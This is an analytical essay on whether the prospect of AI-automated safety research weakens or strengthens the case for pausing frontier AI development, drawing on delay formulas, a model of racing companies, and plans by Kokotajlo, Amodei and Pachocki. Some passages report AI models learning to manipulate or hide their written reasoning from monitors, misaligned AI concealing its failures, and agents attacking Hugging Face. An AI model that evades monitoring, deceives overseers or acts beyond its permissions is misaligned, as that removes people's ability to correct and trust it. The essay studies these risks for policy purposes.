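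Some argue that the prospect of automating safety research gives AI companies an excuse to keep racing. The usual reply is that they would race anyway because of money and rivalry. Karnofsky writes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning".

The reply is persuasive for companies that care little about safety, but much weaker for a company whose staff and board would stop a project they thought was reckless. They would need a reason to continue, and the hope of valuable safety research could be one. The excuse argument therefore applies best to the most cautious developers, and their restraint is also the easiest to lose.

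### Does good news reduce public support for regulation?

Critics also fear that voters will see less need for regulation when they hear that AI is helping to solve safety problems. No published survey experiment appears to have tested this. The closest evidence comes from climate policy, where in most experiments, reading about a technical remedy had little effect on support for cutting emissions.

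Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether news about AI repairing alignment failures reduces support for preventive measures. One group would read a news story about such repairs, a second would read the same story with its limitations explained, and a third would read an unrelated story about AI. Everyone would then answer questions about licensing, liability and a pause in development. The researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 70% to 65%.

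Like the climate experiments, this would not show how policymakers respond. A smaller study of legislative staff could be more informative, because staff help write the rules and hear directly from companies about their plans.

### How much the published reasons reveal

Anthropic didn't cite automated safety research when it dropped its promise to pause, but this is only weak evidence that the prospect of it played no part. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that it played a part. Anthropic's silence lowers that chance to 17% if the company would have mentioned such a motive 80% of the time, but only to 44% if it would have done so 20% of the time.

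It isn't obvious which figure is closer to the truth. Anthropic says openly that it wants AI to do alignment research, so it has little reason to hide that hope. But a company would sound reckless if it said it was weakening a promise because it expected AI to solve the problem later. Leaders may also not know how much that hope has influenced them.

Anthropic's stated reasons are still useful because they point to other causes that were probably enough on their own. A company facing strong rivals and little regulation might well have dropped a potentially ruinous promise even if nobody had suggested automating safety research.

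The effect of automated safety work is easier to trace when a company uses that work to decide whether to end a restriction. The closest example is OpenAI's restart in October. The company used its agents' tests to find and fix weaknesses before it resumed training, and it could show what they had found. The restart responded to completed work, so it isn't mitigation deterrence, but it could be risk compensation if the fixes made OpenAI more willing to take risks.

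The ban on internet access during training could be a better test. If OpenAI lifts the ban after independent reviewers confirm that the new safeguards work, it will have relied on a remedy it already has. If it instead lifts the ban because it expects AI to produce those safeguards soon, that would be direct evidence that the prospect of automated safety work led it to drop a preventive measure.

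## Why automated safety research can also strengthen the case for slowing down

A delay is worth more when people can get more done during it, so expecting AI to automate safety work can be a reason to slow down. In 2026 OpenAI paused training while also expecting AI to take over most of its security work.

Faster safety research makes a pause in AI development more valuable up to a point, and less valuable beyond it. Suppose, for illustration, that human researchers would need ten years to make the next AI system safe, and that companies and governments would accept a pause of at most two years. Without help from AI, most of the work would be unfinished when the pause ended. If AI made the research five times as fast, the researchers could just finish in two years. If AI made it 50 times as fast, they would need only about ten weeks, and most of the pause would be unnecessary.

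### What to do with the extra time

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that pausing made little sense then because it was unclear how to use the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

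Amodei thinks researchers can still learn much more from today's models. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He would also use the time for interpretability, more testing and better day-to-day operations, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

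This argument relies on having better models to study, and would hold even if people did all the studying. But it works the same way as the argument from AI labour, because in both cases a month of delay produces more safety knowledge than it used to.

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safe development depends on progress in safety research, good evaluation of the risks, and restraint in building more capable systems. At each stage, developers need enough time to make sure that the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. Automated alignment research helps a lot because it lets them do more in the time they have, but they still need enough time.

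Pachocki also sees the best way forward as a combination of steering automated research towards alignment and monitoring, and coordinating to slow development until people have confidence in those measures. He says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but doesn't prioritise this, because automated alignment research and AI's growing role in its own development are more urgent.

Kahn finds a circular argument in the same essay. Pachocki says the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI, so his answer to dangerous AI is more powerful AI. Yet he also wants companies to slow down. These positions conflict if OpenAI has to slow down alone, but they are easier to reconcile if everyone slows down together, because there is then less dangerous AI to defend against. Pachocki also warns against letting the need for defence become "an excuse for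 recklessness".

### What one more month is worth

A short formula shows when better research strengthens the case for delay. It is a simplification that doesn't come from any of these authors.

Let R be the danger that later AI systems would pose if developers built them without further safety research. Let σ (sigma) be the productivity of that research, so that a σ of 0.04 means each month removes about 4% of the danger that remains. After t months the danger has shrunk to

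R × e<sup>−σt</sup>,

and one more month removes roughly

σR × e<sup>−σt</sup>.

A higher σ means researchers get more done in the extra month, which raises its value, but also that they have already removed more of the danger, which lowers it. The two effects balance at σ = 1/t, so after a 12-month delay, another month is worth most when σ is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The last column of this table shows how long a delay should last if each month does as much harm as 1% of R, for example through lost medical advances. In that case, developers should keep delaying until another month would remove less than 1% of R.

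| Productivity of research (σ) | Danger left after 12 months | Danger removed by one more month | Best length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89% of R | 0.9% of R | None |
| 0.04 | 62% of R | 2.5% of R | 35 months |
| 0.083 | 37% of R | 3.1% of R | 25 months |
| 0.25 | 5% of R | 1.2% of R | 13 months |

If safety research is very unproductive, there is no point in delaying. More productive research justifies a long delay, and still more productive research justifies a shorter one because researchers finish most of the work sooner. The danger that remains at the end of the delay keeps falling as research improves, from 25% of R at a σ of 0.04 to 4% at a σ of 0.25. A developer that shortens its delay because its safety research has improved may therefore be acting sensibly.

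The harm comes from shortening the pause while expecting an improvement that doesn't happen. If a developer plans on a σ of 0.25 but gets 0.04, it ends the pause after 13 months with 60% of the danger left. With an accurate estimate, it would have paused for 35 months, with 25% left.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer. Existing systems may do harm during a delay, research on today's models may not apply to later ones, and a rival may not wait.

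### Slowing down now or later

The same reasoning can justify putting off a slowdown. If AI will be much better at safety research in two years, a one-month slowdown then will produce more knowledge than one now.

Suppose the world will accept only 12 months of delay in total, and research has a σ of 0.02 with today's AI and 0.08 with the AI of two years from now. A pause today would leave 79% of the later danger, and a pause in two years would leave 38%. The later pause is much better if it happens. But if there is less than about a 35% chance that companies and governments will go through with the later pause, they should pause today.

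Developers may find it harder to pause in two years, because they will have more money invested in AI and possibly closer rivals. The systems they build before then could also cause a disaster. So the promise of automated research can lead people to skip a modest slowdown now in favor of a better one that never happens. This is another form of mitigation deterrence, in which people count on a future pause as well as a future remedy.

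Someone could repeat Amodei's argument against the 2023 pause every year, since there will always be better models to learn from later. But he gives specific reasons for slowing down now. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved in ways that he thinks could be catastrophic in a more capable system. He worries that such agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

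Anyone who prefers to slow down later has a strong reason to prepare now, because that plan is unlikely to work without tools for coordinating a slowdown. In 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted ways to coordinate a slowdown later and did not call for an immediate one.

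### A decade of slower progress

The most detailed plan for combining delay with AI labour is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group. The scenario is a recommendation to governments rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The aim is to stretch a transition that might otherwise take one year over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

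Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published:

- Governments buy time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself.
- Companies publish how they train their models and what their research clusters are doing.
- Many companies and countries get access to advanced AI, so that no small group controls it.
- The slowdown is reversible. If the agreement collapses, governments destroy the data centres that companies have built since it began, so that the race doesn't restart with far more computing power than before.

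In the mid-2030s, development stops at AI that outperforms the best human experts, and the pause can last until alignment is solved. Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve alignment in a decade by themselves. But he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years.

He adds that the AIs doing the research must be aligned and not deceiving anyone, so the plan needs time both before and after AI can take over the research. He expects a few months to be too short because a misaligned AI may hide its failures until it no longer needs to. Developers may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some training runs with a different design.

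Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that governments adopt the plan or something like it at 5 to 20%. Even if governments do, he thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Overall, he thinks people will not solve these problems in time.

### What happens when companies race

Delay may be valuable to the world, but each company gets only part of that value. The economist Li Gan uses a model of racing AI companies to estimate how much difference this makes.

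The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research, and reaching the end point earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

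Some of the danger builds up each month that a powerful system is in use, and the rest comes from each step to a more capable system. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger at every later stage. Slowing down gives researchers more time before each step, but it also keeps each dangerous system in use for longer.

Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly hazard over the whole period. If the companies chose one speed for all of them, they would accept another month of delay to cut this total by at least 0.0025. A racing company would require a cut of 0.083, 33 times as much, mainly because delay would give its rivals a better chance at the prize, and partly because it counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds.

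These are some of his results:

| Policy | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three companies race, each spending 5% of its computing power on safety | 75% |
| Three companies race, each spending 25% on safety | 53.6% |
| One company almost stops capability research and the others respond | 57% |
| One speed for all companies, with at most 12 months of delay | 47% |
| One speed for all companies, with no limit on delay | 5.8% |
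| One speed for all companies, with 25% spent on safety | 4.1% |

In the model, forcing every company to spend five times as much on safety helps, but the companies respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, leaving none to serve customers. This response is probably exaggerated, because the model's companies earn nothing from customers during the race, and real companies need that income.

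The common speed limit has a much larger effect, but it is also much more demanding, because capability research falls to 0.06% of computing power and the period lasts 69 months instead of 18. Development can continue on such a small share only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, 0.06% of the companies' computing power after 69 months would be more than all they had at the start.

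Gan also varies how productive safety research is. If it became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies speed up in response, so the risk falls only to 66%. The extra speed offsets about a quarter of the reduction in risk, far less than the full offset Peltzman claimed for car safety.

If safety research produced no knowledge, nobody in the model would have a reason to slow down, because delay would only mean more time with dangerous systems. As research becomes more productive, the value of another month of delay rises and later falls, as in the simple formula. With Gan's main numbers, companies that share one speed are already past the point where that value peaks. When research improves by a quarter, they choose to go somewhat faster and their risk falls from 5.8% to 4.9%, although the whole period still lasts almost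 five years.

All these figures rest on judgements. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies from an example by the AI Futures Project. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, but the 40% is the group's guess about a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common speed limit lowers it to 3.8%, so the limit still helps but there is much less risk to remove.

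The main version of the model also leaves out gradual gains from automated safety research, because it assumes that AI gets no better at this research as it becomes more capable. Yet it assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, for example because such an AI can help align its successors. If automated safety research doesn't ultimately succeed, the risk is higher than 5.8% even on the slow path.

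Gan's model of racing companies and his related model of how to divide computing power appear in two working papers from November 2026, neither of which has been peer reviewed. He used Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked its output.

### Who should pay for more safety research

A company that wants to give more computing power to safety has to take it from customers or from capability research. In his paper on dividing computing power, Gan asks which of these two options reduces danger more for each unit of service that customers lose.

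If the computing power is taken from serving customers, they get less service now, but better models still arrive on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays those models and gives safety researchers more time before each step, so in his main case the same amount of computing power removes 25% more danger. But customers go without the better models during the delay.

The answer depends on what the chips do when capability research is finished. If they can all serve customers at once, finishing early is very valuable and delay is expensive:

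| After capability research ends | Danger removed per unit of lost service, if customers pay | Danger removed per unit of lost service, if capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
| All the freed chips can serve customers | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| None of them can | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The two sources of computing power are equally good if customers can use 63.5% of all computing power at that point. If customers can use less than that, some should come from capability research. Some should also come from capability research if it already uses more than about 64% of a company's computing power, because a small cut then causes little delay. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power goes to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free access to Claude and internal use, so it doesn't establish that capability research alone is above 64%.

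In the main case, a regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. Spending the computing power this frees on safety, most of it early, cuts the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any model. Early spending works best because what is learned early lowers the risk at every later stage. So a company could do much more for safety without slowing down, but in Gan's models the risk becomes very low only with a long delay.

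### Would time for alignment mean anything?

Economics blogger Nicholas Decker regards alignment research as a form of capability research and doubts that a period of "researching alignment" would mean anything. If engineers learn to make AI safe only by building and improving it, σ is close to zero during a pause and the case for delay fails.

Pachocki's essay supports part of this. He writes that concrete progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI. For example, OpenAI could monitor its models' written reasoning only after it had developed models that reason in writing.

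But he also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on this kind of monitoring. The models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI often has to supervise those messages, and supervising the reasoning mixed in with them could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Gains in capability made this monitoring possible, but further gains are making it less useful, so researchers may learn more by spending longer with models they can still monitor.

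The August 2026 experiments are also evidence against the strong form of Decker's view. Anthropic's agents reduced ten alignment failures in existing small models, without anyone having to build a more capable model first. But those failures were measurable, and Decker may be closer to the truth about problems that will appear only in stronger systems. A pause would be easier to defend if developers said in advance which questions they meant to answer during it.

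### A halt that doesn't rely on AI

Some people want to stop AI development without counting on AI to solve alignment in the meantime. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance of extinction or a lasting loss of human control at 98% if the big AI companies keep advancing in anything like the way they do now. The reader wants governments to close the companies and ban anyone from funding AI research or training new researchers.

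Until that is possible, the reader would restrict publication, because a published discovery might let someone build superintelligence without a giant data centre. AI 2040 proposes the opposite, requiring companies to publish their research. Gan's model offers some support for publication, since companies that share every discovery at once can't get ahead of one another and so have no reason to race. But he averages the companies' research instead of adding it together, so his model leaves out the faster progress that the reader fears sharing would cause.

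Another reader proposed using the time to make people more intelligent, so that wiser generations could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. Kokotajlo replied that this was very unlikely to reach most of the population even within 60 years, and that a small enhanced group might build superintelligence faster. The AI Futures Project does include a longer halt, Plan S, as an alternative, and one of its authors wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

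The choice between the two kinds of plan depends on how much people trust AI researchers and how long they think an agreement can last. In an invented example, people working alone have a σ of 0.01 and need 25 years to remove 95% of the danger, while people working with AI have a σ of 0.083 and need three years. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 28% chance of lasting 25 years and an 86% chance of lasting three. Suppose the work is worth nothing if the agreement collapses early or the AI's research is untrustworthy. The long halt is then the better choice for anyone who thinks the AI's research has less than about a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy.

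In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that people can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Supporters of a halt also disagree with Amodei most about whether people can build AI safely.

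### Rules that keep the promise from replacing prevention

Governments could let companies benefit from automated safety research without letting them count on it in advance. Companies would have to meet current requirements with work they have already done, an approach similar to setting separate climate targets for emission cuts and carbon removal. Several proposed rules could do this, but each depends on inspectors checking something that is hard to check.

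**Minimum safety shares.** The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research that outsiders can read. To enforce this, inspectors would have to know how many chips a company has and what they are running. Kokotajlo thinks counting the chips is feasible, because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that companies could declare. Monitoring hardware might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

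Safety research can be hard to tell from capability research. If a company must spend 20% on safety and meets half of that by relabeling capability research, it really spends only 10%. Publishing the research would help, since outsiders could see what the company had counted as safety. They would also have to judge its quality, because a company could easily fill a quota with poor AI-written papers.

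A government could set a risk ceiling, forbidding development whenever the monthly risk of catastrophe rises above a certain level. Independent assessors would have to estimate that risk, counting only safeguards that already work, and track the total risk over time. A company that stays at a ceiling of 1% a month runs a total risk of about 17% over 18 months, but 50% over 69 months. A monthly ceiling can therefore make a slow path look safe even as its total risk grows, so the permitted monthly risk should fall over time.

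**Safety cases before training continues.** Pachocki wants developers to build safety cases for increasingly capable AI and to let their confidence in safety limit how fast they scale. Reviewers would have to check that the evidence applies to the system the developer is about to train, and that the reassuring results don't all depend on the same assumption. If AI wrote part of the case, reviewers would also need to know how often they miss its mistakes. A gap in the case would remain a gap even if the developer planned to have AI fill it later.

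Amodei wants every leading AI company to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

This access could also help detect displacement, because evaluators could see when managers refused requests for safety staff or computing power, and why. But the evaluators would need to be free to publish their findings, and someone would have to check that they didn't depend on the company for income. If they only checked whether the company kept its promises, they couldn't prevent it from making weaker ones.

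Rules other than speed limits don't necessarily slow development. In Gan's model, the White House Accord doesn't slow the race, because companies can still choose their own speed under its audits. Amodei's outline for legislation includes a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Kokotajlo suggests that companies might have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development.

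Inspectors would then have to tell research from customer service. They can often do this today, because training a model uses chips differently than answering a customer's question does. But an AI agent doing research also works by running a trained model, so its work may look much like customer service. If inspectors could identify and limit all research by AI agents, they would limit safety research too. The 80/20 rule would need an exception for safety research, and inspectors would again have to decide which work qualifies.
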